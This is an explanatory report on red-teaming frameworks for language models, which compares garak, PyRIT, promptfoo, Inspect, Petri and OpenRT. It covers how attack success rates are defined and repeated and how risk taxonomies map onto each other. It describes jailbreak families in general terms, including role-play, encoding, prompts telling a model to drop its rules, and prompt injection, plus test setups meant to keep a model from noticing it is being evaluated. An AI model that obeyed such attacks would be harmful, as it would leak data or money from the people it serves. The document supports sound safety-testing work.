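# Red-teaming frameworks for large language models: what makes adversarial tests repeatable across teams

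## What a red-team test consists of and what it means to repeat it

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before a hostile party does. When the system is a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, testers try to make it produce output its developer does not want, such as insults, private data or help with a crime. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming method, uses the definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which calls red teaming "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. On this account, the process is adversarial because the tester is trying to get a bad reply, which an ordinary user might get by accident.

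Developers and researchers now routinely turn red-team results into percentages and use them to rank models or to show that a fix worked. These uses are sound only if somebody else could repeat the test and get about the same figure. Frameworks are meant to help with this. A framework is a set of parts and rules that testers use to build an attack exercise, and it may be software, a written procedure, or both.

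### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming began in the 1960s, when the US military used Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). The idea later spread to computer security. In June 1997, for example, the US Department of Defense held an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which the National Security Agency played the red team and mounted mock cyber attacks. Companies now hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. Their success is usually easy to recognise, because they either got into the protected system or did not.

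A chatbot is harder to score because it accepts any text and people disagree about which replies are harmful. The need for testing was clear by 2016, when Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users goaded it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Two studies from 2022, one with human attackers and one with automated ones, set the pattern for much of the later work.

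In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The workers produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. The researchers chose not to define "harmful", which they considered complex and subjective. Each worker rated their own success from 0 to 4, and three reviewers then re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the four raters was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers collapsed the scale to yes or no.

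The choice of scorer changed the conclusion. By the workers' own ratings, attack success showed no clear trend with model size. The researchers also scored the conversations with a separate model, which they had trained on workers' judgments of which of two replies was worse. By that score, larger assistants trained with human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones. The group had worked in isolation and asked the field to agree on shared norms. Its list of open questions included "What constitutes a successful red team attempt?"

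In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind ran tests without human testers. One language model wrote test questions, the target chatbot replied, and a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) labelled each reply as offensive or not. This let them run half a million questions in a single experiment. Many later automated tests use the same three stages.

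### One test, part by part

Suppose an online shop for kitchen appliances wants to put an assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders in the shop's database and can issue refunds of up to 50 euros. Before the launch, the shop asks a team to attack the assistant.

The team starts with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what counts as success. Here the attacker is a customer who has only the chat window, wants other people's data or the shop's money, and gives up after an hour. The attack succeeds if the assistant discloses a true fact from another customer's order or pays out money the shop does not owe. A dishonest employee who can read the system prompt (the standing instructions the shop gives the model) would require a different threat model and test.

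*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the same idea in a threat model with three components: a success criterion, a distribution over the goals an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack. The distribution matters because no team can test everything a dishonest customer might want. The goals a team writes down are a sample, and the result applies to the wider population of goals only as far as the sample resembles it.

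Next the team picks risk categories from a risk taxonomy, an organised list of harms or weaknesses. Disclosure of personal data and financial loss are obvious choices for the shop. Within each category, the team writes attack goals, each a single unwanted behaviour stated as a base request. One goal might be to obtain the delivery address on someone else's order. In this example, the team writes 100 goals.

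An attack method turns a goal into one or more inputs. The simplest method is to ask outright. Others include asking the model to play a character, persuading it gradually over several messages, and using automated search to find wording that gets around its training. The choice of method can determine whether a goal is easy or nearly impossible to achieve.

The target is the whole assistant as configured, so the team has to record the model version, the system prompt, the tools the assistant can call, any filters on its input or output, and the sampling settings. These settings include temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At most temperatures, the assistant can refuse a request for an address and then provide the address when given the same input again.

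An attempt is one input and the model's response to it, but not all teams count this way. Ganguli and colleagues counted a whole conversation, typically one to four exchanges, as a single attack, so their totals can't be compared directly with counts of individual messages.

A judge then decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Suppose the shop's team uses a rule that searches for any text in the format of a postal address. Language models can make addresses up, and Ganguli and colleagues found that some of the personal details the assistant supplied in their data appeared to be neither real nor accurate. The rule would flag an invented address as a leak, even though the threat model requires a true fact from a real order. It would also miss a response that revealed only what the stranger had bought. For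 this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success criterion, which defines what the shop cares about, from the judge, which applies it imperfectly.

With, say, ten attempts on each goal, the team still needs an aggregation rule to reduce ten verdicts to one. Suppose a single attempt out of ten produces the address. Under the rule "success if any attempt succeeds", the attacker has reached the goal. Under a majority rule the attacker has failed. If only the first attempt counts, the answer depends on which of the ten came first. The attack success rate, or ASR, is then

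ASR = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n,

where n is the number of goals and aᵢ is 1 if the attacker reached goal i under the stated rule, and 0 otherwise. The name misleads, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because it suggests a share of attacks when the figure is normally a share of goals.

The last step is the report. A useful report gives the rate and all the choices behind it. It also gives the severity of what the testers found, because the formula counts a leaked home address and a wrongly granted two-euro refund equally.

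### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

Not every exercise needs all of this. Suppose a tester gets the assistant to read out a stranger's address. One saved transcript, checked against the order database, is enough to show that the assistant can do this and that the shop has something to fix. It hardly matters how many attempts the tester made or whether anyone could repeat the steps. The finding stands even if a colleague tries the same input and gets a refusal, because the model's replies vary by chance. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" and leave it out of their criticism of success rates.

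Loose instructions are well suited to finding new kinds of attacks. Ganguli and colleagues kept theirs open to encourage creativity, yet their data set of nearly 39,000 attacks still lacked a class of role-play attacks that succeeded when the researchers informally attacked the models themselves. A rigid procedure would probably have left larger gaps.

The shop needs a measurement to find out how often the assistant leaks addresses or whether last week's patch helped, and the result depends on the test procedure. In the DeepMind study, Perez and colleagues kept the chatbot and the classifier the same and changed only how the attacking model produced its questions. When that model simply continued a list of questions to ask someone, 3.7% of the chatbot's replies were offensive. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for questions that drew offensive replies, the share passed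 40%. Nearly four in five of those later questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacking model had learned to exploit one weak spot repeatedly.

The lower figure is the chatbot's rate of offensive replies to fairly ordinary conversation openers, and the higher one is its rate against an opponent that has learned what provokes such replies, so neither is its one real rate. Perez and colleagues likewise treat an absence of failures as evidence of low risk only for the kind of inputs that the testers tried. Published exercises also differ in far more than how they generate questions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and concluded that the instructions for two tests of one system for the same class of harm may have almost no properties in common.

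### Repeatability, reproducibility, comparability

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for getting a result again, set out by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM (2012) defines repeatability conditions as those in which the same operators use the same procedure and measuring system in the same place, and take their measurements within a short time. *Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) rules for checking published results, applies the idea to computing because it treats an experiment's result as a measurement of a "virtual object".

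For the shop, repeatability means that its own team runs the 100 goals on Monday and again on Tuesday, against the same version of the assistant, and gets the same rate within a stated margin. The team has to restore the order database between runs, or Tuesday's attacks will target orders that the assistant has already refunded. Even then, the two rates will rarely be identical. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker has a 20% chance of reaching each goal, independently of the others. The standard deviation is then √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, for each rate and about 5.7 points for the difference between two runs, so results of 17% and 23% would be no cause for concern. JCGM calls two results compatible when they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of their difference. With a multiple of two, the team could accept any gap under about 11 points.

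Reproducibility involves a different team, but sources define it differently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" when the group develops its own. Before 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round, and older computing papers may use them that way. JCGM uses "reproducibility" more broadly, for cases where the operators, locations and measuring systems all change and the procedures may change too. ACM's current, narrower sense suits red teaming better, because if two teams write their own goals and build their own judges, nobody can tell which part of the test made their results differ.

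To let an outside team repeat the test, the shop would in practice have to give it the exact wording of the goals, the attack software and its settings, the target's full configuration, a copy of the order database, the judge and its instructions, and the aggregation rule. Human attackers cannot be handed over this way. In the Anthropic study, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers made some 80% of the attacks, and the researchers estimated that some workers were much better at attacking than others. A second team with different people is therefore using a somewhat different attack method, even if everyone reads the same instructions.

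A result can pass both checks and still tell us nothing about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining bad behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", a definition that would give every team the same count.

Results from different tests are comparable if they measure the same quantity, so that a difference between them is meaningful. JCGM gives the example of the distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London, which are comparable because documented chains of calibration connect both to the same unit, for instance the metre. Harmfulness has no such unit, but JCGM also allows a measurement procedure to serve as the common reference, which is probably the most that red teamers can hope for at present. If the shop wants to compare its assistant's rate with a competitor's, both sets of testers need the same threat model, goals of the same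 kind, the same number of attempts and the same aggregation rule. They also need a judge that makes the same errors at the same rate on both assistants. The two shops' tests could each be perfectly reproducible and still meet none of these conditions.

Suppose two teams test the kitchen shop's assistant with the same 100 attack goals. The first reports an attack success rate of 6% and the second reports 78%. (Both figures are invented.) The assistant did not change between the tests, neither team miscounted, and the gap is far too wide to be chance. Each team publishes its list of goals, the version of the assistant and the final percentage, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that percentage. Such omissions are common in real work. In their literature review, Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the attack success rate were frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying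 code often left out the calculation. The shop now has two conflicting reports and has to decide whether to launch.

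## How software frameworks divide a test into parts

Software frameworks make it easier to supply the details that the shop's two testing teams left out. A tester who runs an attack through a framework has to choose an attack method, a number of attempts, a judge and an aggregation rule, or accept the defaults. These choices usually end up in a script or configuration file that another team can load. The main open frameworks divide a test into broadly the same parts, but they use different names for the parts and differ on where one part ends and the next begins. The second difference causes more trouble for anyone who wants to repeat a test.

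### Six frameworks

The chip maker NVIDIA maintains garak, the Generative AI Red-teaming & Assessment Kit, which scans a model for known weaknesses much as older security tools scan a network. According to AppSec Santa, a website about security tools, everything in garak is a plugin. Probes produce the test inputs, generators connect to the target, detectors examine the responses, evaluators compile the results and harnesses organise the run. Optional plugins called buffs alter the inputs before they reach the target.

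In garak, "generator" means the model under test, because that model generates the text that the detectors examine. Even specialists misread the term. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes garak's generators as the part that creates the test prompts, but the probes do that.

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, comes from Microsoft's AI red team. A dataset supplies prompts, and converters change their form, for instance by translating them or turning them into a Word document. A target receives the converted prompts, and a scorer reports whether the attack met its objective. An attack coordinates these parts, and a database called memory stores the conversations and scores. Microsoft says that all the components should be swappable, but that some scenarios have required changes to the architecture.

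Promptfoo, from a start-up of the same name, splits the attacker's side of a test into plugins and strategies. Each plugin generates hostile inputs for one type of weakness, such as exposure of personal data. Strategies deliver those inputs, either in a simple encoding or over a conversation of many turns. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a loop in which the software refines its attack until it detects a vulnerability or runs out of attempts. A team that uses this loop adopts the aggregation rule "success if any attempt succeeds", whether or not it reports doing so.

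Inspect, a general evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides a test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the samples, the solver carries out the steps that turn a sample into a final response, and the scorer grades the outcome. No part is reserved for an attacker. Red teamers can put a fixed attack text in the dataset, but an attack that reacts to the target's replies belongs in the solver.

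Anthropic's Petri replaces the list of inputs with an agent, a language model that takes many steps towards a goal. As Anthropic describes it, an auditor model receives seed instructions on what to explore. The auditor talks to the target and can invent tools for it, fake the tools' output, set its system prompt and roll the conversation back to try something else. A judge model then rates each transcript on scales from 0 to 1. Anthropic tried the first release on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Rolling back makes attempts hard to count, because three tries from the same point in a conversation could count as one attempt or three.

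*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with six parts and 37 attack methods. Most of the parts have a registry, a list where programmers add new components by name. Users can then select a component by that name in a configuration file, without changing the core code.

| Framework | Attack goal | Attack method | Target | Judge | Aggregation | What runs the test |
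|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | probe | probe, buff | generator | detector | evaluator | harness |
| PyRIT | dataset, objective | attack technique, converter | target | scorer | attack result | attack (formerly orchestrator) |
| promptfoo | plugin | strategy | target | evaluation engine | stopping rule | client and configuration file |
| Inspect | dataset | solver | model | scorer | metric | task |
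| Petri | seed instruction | auditor | target | judge | none built into the three stages | auditing loop |
| OpenRT | dataset | attack | model | judge | evaluator | orchestrator |

The frameworks differ more than the table suggests. Many garak probes are predefined sets of prompts that combine the attack goal with the attack method, so a user who wants the same goals with a different method may have to write a new probe. A promptfoo user can keep the plugin and change only the strategy. Petri differs in what counts as part of the target. The kitchen shop's system prompt is part of its target, but Petri's auditor can write the system prompt itself, which makes it part of the attack.

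### Renamed parts and new releases

PyRIT has changed its vocabulary the most. In *PyRIT* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, orchestrators carry out the attacks. Microsoft's documentation still used that word in January 2025, but by March 2026 "attack" had replaced it in otherwise identical sentences. Version 1.0.0, released on 24 July 2026, renamed strategies to techniques and changed how conversations are stored, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a summary of the release notes by the consultancy Rubinlake. Scripts and saved results from earlier versions therefore need migration. A team that wants to repeat a PyRIT test from 2025 has to install the old release or translate the old script, and translating it may introduce differences.

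The same release added attack techniques ported from garak. A ported attack may not give the same results in both tools, because the code around it is different. Developers also continue to release new versions of both tools. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page on the Python Package Index lists version 1.2.1 and advises users to read the documentation for the version they have installed. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* counts three garak releases between May and September 2026, after the one AppSec Santa dates to February.

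Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in May. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently. Anthropic explains that an add-on called Dish lets testers use the target's real system prompt and its real scaffold, the software that wraps around a model in actual use, to make the model less likely to notice that it is in a test. Dish also makes tests easier to repeat because the system prompt is again part of the target, where a second team can copy it.

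### One question in two frameworks

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) gives a harmless test case that shows how much of a test carries over from one tool to another. A question-answering system receives a passage about the Normans and a question about how their Mediterranean origins influenced their architecture. The question wrongly assumes that the Normans came from southern France. A faithful answer sticks to the passage and corrects the mistake. The attack succeeds if the system answers as though the premise were true.

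In PyRIT, a team would follow Microsoft's general pattern for attacks. It would first create a context containing the objective (the target accepts the false origin) and the seed prompt (the passage and the question). It would then choose a single-turn attack, which sends the prompt once, and leave out the converters because the question doesn't need to be disguised. PyRIT supports true/false scorers, so the team could use one to check whether the answer treats the Normans as southerners. The software would then send the prompt, score the reply and return a result.

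To move the test to OpenRT, the team puts the question in a dataset file and the target's name and temperature in the configuration. OpenRT's attack methods are designed to get harmful requests past a model's defences, which this test doesn't need to do, so the team writes and registers a short attack class that sends the text unchanged.

The judge is a worse fit. OpenRT's standard scale runs from 1, when the model proactively refuses, to 5, when it fully complies with a harmful instruction. Right and wrong answers about Mediterranean arches involve neither, so the team has to write new instructions for the judge and decide which scores mean yes and no. The judge also needs the passage to check the answer against. Wang and colleagues list the fields in the record that each attack returns, which include the query, the final prompt, the response and the conversation history but no source text.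 The team would have to paste the passage into the query or add a field to the record.

The team can reuse the passage, the question, the wording of the criterion and the target's settings, but it has to rewrite the connection to the target, the delivery code and the judge. Each rewrite could accidentally change the test. For example, one version might put the passage in the system prompt and the other in the user's message.

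Error handling can also change the result. OpenRT's orchestrator logs any run that crashes and stores it as a failed attack. Suppose the target's service times out on 20 of 100 questions and the target accepts the false premise in 40 of the other 80. OpenRT would report an attack success rate of 40%, while a tool that left out the crashed runs would report 50%.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one automated-search method succeeded 83.5% of the time against the model Mistral Large 3 and never against Llama 4 Scout, although several other methods succeeded against Scout more than 90% of the time. Scout may be immune to that method, or the runs may have crashed. The published success rate would be zero either way, so a reader would need the error log to tell which happened.

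### Parts that depend on each other

Swapping one part can also change what another part does. In OpenRT's example code, an attack that improves its prompt over several rounds takes the judge as one of its inputs. Microsoft similarly describes PyRIT's scoring engine as a source of feedback for the attack. With a different judge, such an attack may stop earlier or send the target different prompts. Rescoring old transcripts therefore shows how a new judge rates attacks shaped by the old judge's feedback, but not what would have happened if the new judge had been used during the attack.

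Alotaibi and colleagues avoid this loop. Their attacker model receives the source passage but not the target's replies, so it writes all its questions without feedback. Three judge models then vote on whether each answer is faithful to the passage. The attacker is weaker because it can't learn from its failures, but a second team can send exactly the same questions again.

In their main English experiment, eight attacker models each wrote three kinds of question about 500 passages, and two target models answered them all, for 24,000 interactions. Questions with a false premise succeeded 7.6% of the time against the smaller target and 7.9% against the larger. Difficult but honest questions succeeded 3.85% and 3.35% of the time. (The abstract presents 7.9% as an increase in the success rate, but it is the highest rate that any kind of question reached.)

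The paper describes the framework as modular because any language model can act as attacker, target or judge, and applies it to question answering, summarisation and harmful content. However, it says that a new task requires new criteria for the judges and a new prompt for the attacker. Only the routes by which the models exchange text and the rule for combining the judges' votes stay the same. Because the criteria define what counts as a failure and the prompt defines how the attacker tries to cause one, two studies can use this framework and still measure completely different things.

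Even within a task, results can depend heavily on which model fills a slot. When single models judged the larger target's answers, the success rate ranged from 0.15% to 18.72%, depending on the judge. The average success rate was 5.55% in English and 15.38% in Arabic, but the two experiments used different datasets and some different models, so the paper describes the gap as an observed pattern that has not been confirmed statistically.

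### What makes a run repeatable

Software can remove many accidental differences between two runs by using fixed interfaces, which are rules about what each part of the test receives and returns. OpenRT requires all 37 of its attack methods to return the same kind of record, so the same evaluator can count their results. Without such a rule, each method would need its own counting code, and the definition of success could differ between methods.

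Version pinning means naming the exact release of each program instead of "the latest". The package index publishes a checksum for each PyRIT file, a long number computed from the file's contents, so two teams can confirm they installed the same file. Recording the settings is just as important, because a pinned program can still have hidden defaults. OpenRT's sample configuration gives the target's name, a temperature of 0.7 and the score that counts as success, but not the judge model. Two teams sharing this file could get different judges if the default changed between releases.

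A seed is a number that sets the starting point of a program's random choices, so the program makes the same choices each time it runs with that seed. Alotaibi and colleagues used a fixed seed to draw their 500 passages, so another team with the same data and code can draw the same sample. A seed can also control a model's random choice of words when testers run the model on their own computer, if the rest of the setup is the same.

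Full logs help when two results disagree. Wang and colleagues save a full record of each attack, including the intermediate prompts, the responses and the running time. Garak also writes several kinds of log per run, according to Help Net Security's *Garak* (2025). If the kitchen shop's two teams had kept such logs, the shop could check them for the goals on which the teams disagreed. It might find that both teams got the same reply and judged it differently, or that the second team succeeded only on its ninth attempt. It could also have a third party judge both sets of replies again.

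The last tool is the container, which packages a program with all the other software it needs so that it runs in the same environment on another machine. *BLACKICE*, by Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, describes a container image from Databricks, a data and AI company, that bundles 14 open-source testing tools, including garak, PyRIT and promptfoo. They modeled it on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with the standard tools for network penetration testing.

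The tools in BlackIce require conflicting versions of the same software libraries. For instance, some older tools for attacking image classifiers won't run alongside PyRIT. The BlackIce image therefore gives most tools their own isolated environment and installs the more customisable ones in a shared environment. A list at the top of the build file fixes each tool's version by release number or Git commit, an identifier for one exact state of the source code. Users can add patches that alter a tool before the build installs it, so a team that wants others to repeat its work has to share its patches as well as the version numbers.

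### What version pinning cannot fix

A container keeps the testing software the same, but the models often run elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a DeepSeek model helped write the attacks and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the results. If a test reaches such models over the internet, a provider can update one, add a filter or withdraw it. If the success rate then changes, a second team using an identical container can't easily tell whether the target became safer, the attacker became weaker or the judge became stricter.

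Some tools rely on a hosted service to write attacks. Promptfoo's client, for example, requests them from AI models in the company's cloud, so fixing the client's version doesn't fix the version of those models. The surest remedy is to use models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, and to keep a copy. That works for the attacker and the judge, but not for a commercial target whose maker doesn't release its weights.

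The other obstacle is that outputs vary between runs. Wang and colleagues set the attacking models' temperature to 1.0 to get more diverse and creative prompts, so a second run will produce different attacks even if no provider has changed anything. They set the judge's temperature to 0 to make its verdicts deterministic. This reduces variation but doesn't always eliminate it, because a hosted model can give slightly different answers depending on how the provider's computers group requests.

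A team can avoid some of this variation by saving the first run's prompts and sending them again. This works well for checking whether a patch stops known attacks, but it doesn't show how the system would fare against an attacker who adapts to the patch, so the measured attack success rate will tend to be too low. The alternative is to measure the variation. Microsoft's red team argues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that automated testing at scale helps with non-deterministic models because it lets testers estimate how likely a failure is. For a repeat test, this means running the whole attack several times and reporting the spread as well as the average.

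### Agents that assemble the test

The newest frameworks use an AI agent to choose the parts. Dheekonda and colleagues describe one from the security company Dreadnode that has a library of more than 45 attack methods, 450 transforms (which do the same job as PyRIT's converters) and 130 scorers. The operator describes the aim in ordinary language, and the agent picks the parts, writes a Python script that combines them, runs it and reports the findings.

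In the paper's case study, the agent tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 68 attack goals. It used three attack methods and five transform settings, including no transform, and made 674 attacks in about three hours. The operator wrote no code. The paper reports an attack success rate of about 85% and says the result validates its claim to have cut the work from weeks to hours.

The 85% figure matches the 573 "findings" that the platform recorded, divided by the 674 attacks. The paper's breakdown lists only 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of the attacks), plus 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals. The full and partial successes total 421, which is also the number of findings that scored at least 0.5. The other 152 findings scored between 0.3 and 0.5. For the totals to add up, the breakdown must count these as refusals, so the 85% apparently includes 152 attacks that the model refused.

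The rates for each attack method are also odd. They are 100%, 100% and 96%, and no weighted average of these comes to 85%, so they must use a different unit from the overall rate, possibly goals instead of attacks. The same model also served as both attacker and judge. These figures come from a platform that logs every prompt, response and score, which suggests that reports need to state their aggregation rule even when the logging is thorough.

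The time claim is weaker still. Nobody carried out the same assessment by hand, so "weeks" is only an estimate. The authors acknowledge that three hours was enough because they used a limited set of attacks and goals, and that full assessments take days in their experience. They also didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. An agent plausibly saves a lot of programming time, but the case study can't show how much.

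A test is easier to repeat if the operator shares the generated script rather than just the request. A language model writes the script, so two people who type the same request may get different ones. The script is ordinary code, which another team can read, pin to a version and run again. Dheekonda and colleagues say that others can reproduce the findings by rerunning the script, though they don't report a second run.

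### Evidence from the toolmakers

Most of what is known about these frameworks comes from the people who build them, many of whom have a commercial interest in the subject. Dheekonda and his co-authors all work for Dreadnode, and their agent requires access to its platform. Dheekonda also co-wrote the paper on PyRIT, a competing tool. Kaplan and colleagues work for Databricks, and they use the company's own security framework as one of two standards for judging BlackIce's coverage. Microsoft and NVIDIA give their tools away but also build them into commercial products. Anthropic developed Petri and, according to Mitchell, has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri's transfer to Meridian Labs makes it somewhat more independent of Anthropic.

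Academic and state-backed authors have an interest in looking original, and it shows in their comparison tables. Wang and colleagues rate ten frameworks on how easy they are to configure and extend, and only their own, OpenRT, scores "high" on either. They rate a framework as highly configurable if it uses YAML, a common format for configuration files, but their table leaves out Promptfoo, which also uses YAML. Alotaibi and colleagues compare nine frameworks on six features, and only theirs has all six. Neither comparison includes a measure of whether repeat tests agree.

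The papers show that the parts can be swapped. Wang and colleagues ran dozens of attack methods against 20 models through one interface, and Alotaibi and colleagues rotated eight models through the attacker's role. A team that can change one part and keep the rest fixed can find out what that part contributes. None of these papers tests whether two teams using the same parts would get the same attack success rate. Outside reviews have so far addressed other questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), for example, used hands-on testing to find out which threats to AI agents PyRIT can cover.

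BlackIce comes closest to addressing repeatability across teams. Kaplan and colleagues say evaluations are hard to reproduce across teams and organisations partly because there is no standard environment, and they built the BlackIce image partly to fix this. They don't report any trial in which two teams used it on the same target. Such a trial would need few resources. Two teams could use the same image, configuration file and downloaded target model, run the test five times each, and compare their verdicts on each goal.

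## Risk taxonomies and how they map onto each other

Two teams can install the same container and still run different tests, because the software doesn't specify which harms to look for. Testers usually choose those from a risk taxonomy. The kitchen shop's team picked two categories, disclosure of personal data and financial loss. It therefore wrote no attack goals about medical advice, and the results give no information about that risk. The team grouped its 100 attack goals by category, and the judge had to check for different things in each, such as a stranger's address in one and an undeserved refund in the other. The team also used the categories as headings in the final report.

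A team using a different taxonomy would write different goals, judge the results by different criteria and report them under different headings. Mapping the headings onto each other afterwards makes the results only partly comparable, because the goals and criteria still differ.

### Harms, weaknesses and techniques

People use "risk taxonomy" to mean a list of harms an AI system can do, weaknesses that make those harms possible, or techniques attackers use. In the shop's case, the harm is that a stranger learns where a customer lives. The weakness might be an order lookup that never checks who is asking. The technique might be asking the assistant to play a character.

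Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They use "hazard" for a potential source of harm, "attack" for the strategy that brings about the harm, and "risk" for the combined likelihood and severity of the outcome. By that definition, most risk taxonomies are misnamed because they don't include likelihoods.

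Some lists mix all of these. *Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)* (2026) groups 30 "risk domains" into six clusters. The cluster for malicious use and security contains jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model reads), which are techniques, as well as disinformation campaigns, which are a harm. A tester who jailbreaks a model into writing disinformation could file the result under either jailbreaking or disinformation.

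### The main lists

In 2024, Slattery and colleagues collected 777 risk statements from 43 earlier frameworks, according to *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025). Although many risk taxonomies exist, red teamers tend to encounter the same few.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, maintains the AILuminate list of hazards, which includes violent crimes, hate, defamation and privacy violations. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes an open drafting process with participants from several fields. The benchmark covers only hazards that can appear in a single reply to a single message, so it leaves out bias, because testers may need repeated interactions to detect it.

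AIR 2024, the AI Risk Taxonomy, is based on existing government and company policies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) describes how researchers read 24 policy documents line by line, without help from language models, and grouped the specific risks they found into progressively broader categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) bases a safety test on this taxonomy. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the 24 documents, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It was the only one that covered the displacement and disempowerment of workers, so none of the remaining documents supports that category.

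The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own list of risks in AI 600-1, its guide to managing generative AI. The list includes data privacy, but also environmental impacts, which no red team can find by attacking a chatbot. *Safety Nudges* (2026) similarly leaves out parts of a widely used taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues because one conversation can't establish unequal access, job losses or environmental damage. A team that adopts a whole general list will end up with categories that contain no tests, and a hurried reader may assume that the team tested those categories and found no problems.

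Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) wrote their taxonomy of harms for the general public. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), they argued that existing lists mainly served researchers and policymakers, and they added categories such as physical and psychological harm. Psychological harm depends on who reads the reply, so a red team would first have to define it by something a judge can see in a transcript.

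The best-known list of weaknesses is the Top 10 for LLM applications from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. It includes sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, where a model has more access or freedom to act than its job requires. For attacker techniques, many security teams use ATLAS, a catalogue from the US nonprofit MITRE. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's immediate aim, such as reconnaissance or stealing data. Many of these techniques concern the computer systems around a model and have little to do with its replies.

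Maple and colleagues, working with MLCommons, classify a much narrower range of techniques: attacks that an outside user can make in one message. Their taxonomy has four families:

- Perturbation changes the wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in another format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or adopt a persona.
- Composition and ordering attacks depend on how the attacker arranges the parts of the message.

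The taxonomy is a tree that was built by searching research databases and code repositories for attacks from 2015 to 2025, drafting categories, and re-sorting the attacks until each had one place. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) adopts the taxonomy unchanged.

The rule that each attack has exactly one place keeps the counts consistent across annotators. If an attack fits two categories, two annotators may file it differently, and the success rate of both categories then depends on who filed it. But the rule also means that Maple and colleagues have to leave out attacks that combine several methods when none is dominant. A PyRIT user can produce such an attack by stacking converters. Maple and colleagues also compared their taxonomy with eight earlier ones on six requirements they had set themselves, and only theirs met all six.

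| Taxonomy | What it lists | Size and levels | Basis | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | harms | 12 hazards in 3 groups | open working group | 1.1 |
| AIR 2024 | mostly harms | 314 risks, grouped into 45, then 16, then 4 categories | 8 government and 16 company policies | 2024 |
| NIST AI 600-1 | mostly harms | 12 risks, one level | NIST's risk management framework and public consultation | July 2024 |
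| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | mostly weaknesses | 10 entries, one level | consensus of practitioners | 2025 edition |
| MITRE ATLAS | techniques | tactics, techniques and sub-techniques; the number varies by release | observed attacks and red-team demonstrations | numbered releases |
| MLCommons attack taxonomy | techniques | 17 mechanisms in 8 categories and 4 families | literature search | February 2026 |

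### One leaked address under four taxonomies

Suppose a tester persuades the shop's assistant to play a character and, in that role, the assistant reads out another customer's address.

Under AILuminate this is a privacy violation, and no other category plausibly fits. But the benchmark tests general-purpose chat systems on single messages, so a good score doesn't show whether a model would protect a shop's order database.

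AIR 2024 offers more choice. The obvious label is "unauthorized privacy violations", a category under legal and rights risks that covers unauthorised access to data and data breaches. AIR 2024 also lists doxxing (exposing someone's private details) as one of 11 kinds of harassment, and this fits at least as well if the attacker in the threat model is a stalker. The two labels belong to different top-level branches, and the transcript alone isn't enough to determine which is right because it doesn't show the attacker's motive.

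If a shop's assistant leaks a customer's order details, the OWASP list classifies the leak as sensitive information disclosure. But if the assistant could look up any customer's order for any user, excessive agency better describes what the shop has to fix. A tester who sees only the chat window may not know enough to choose between the two categories.

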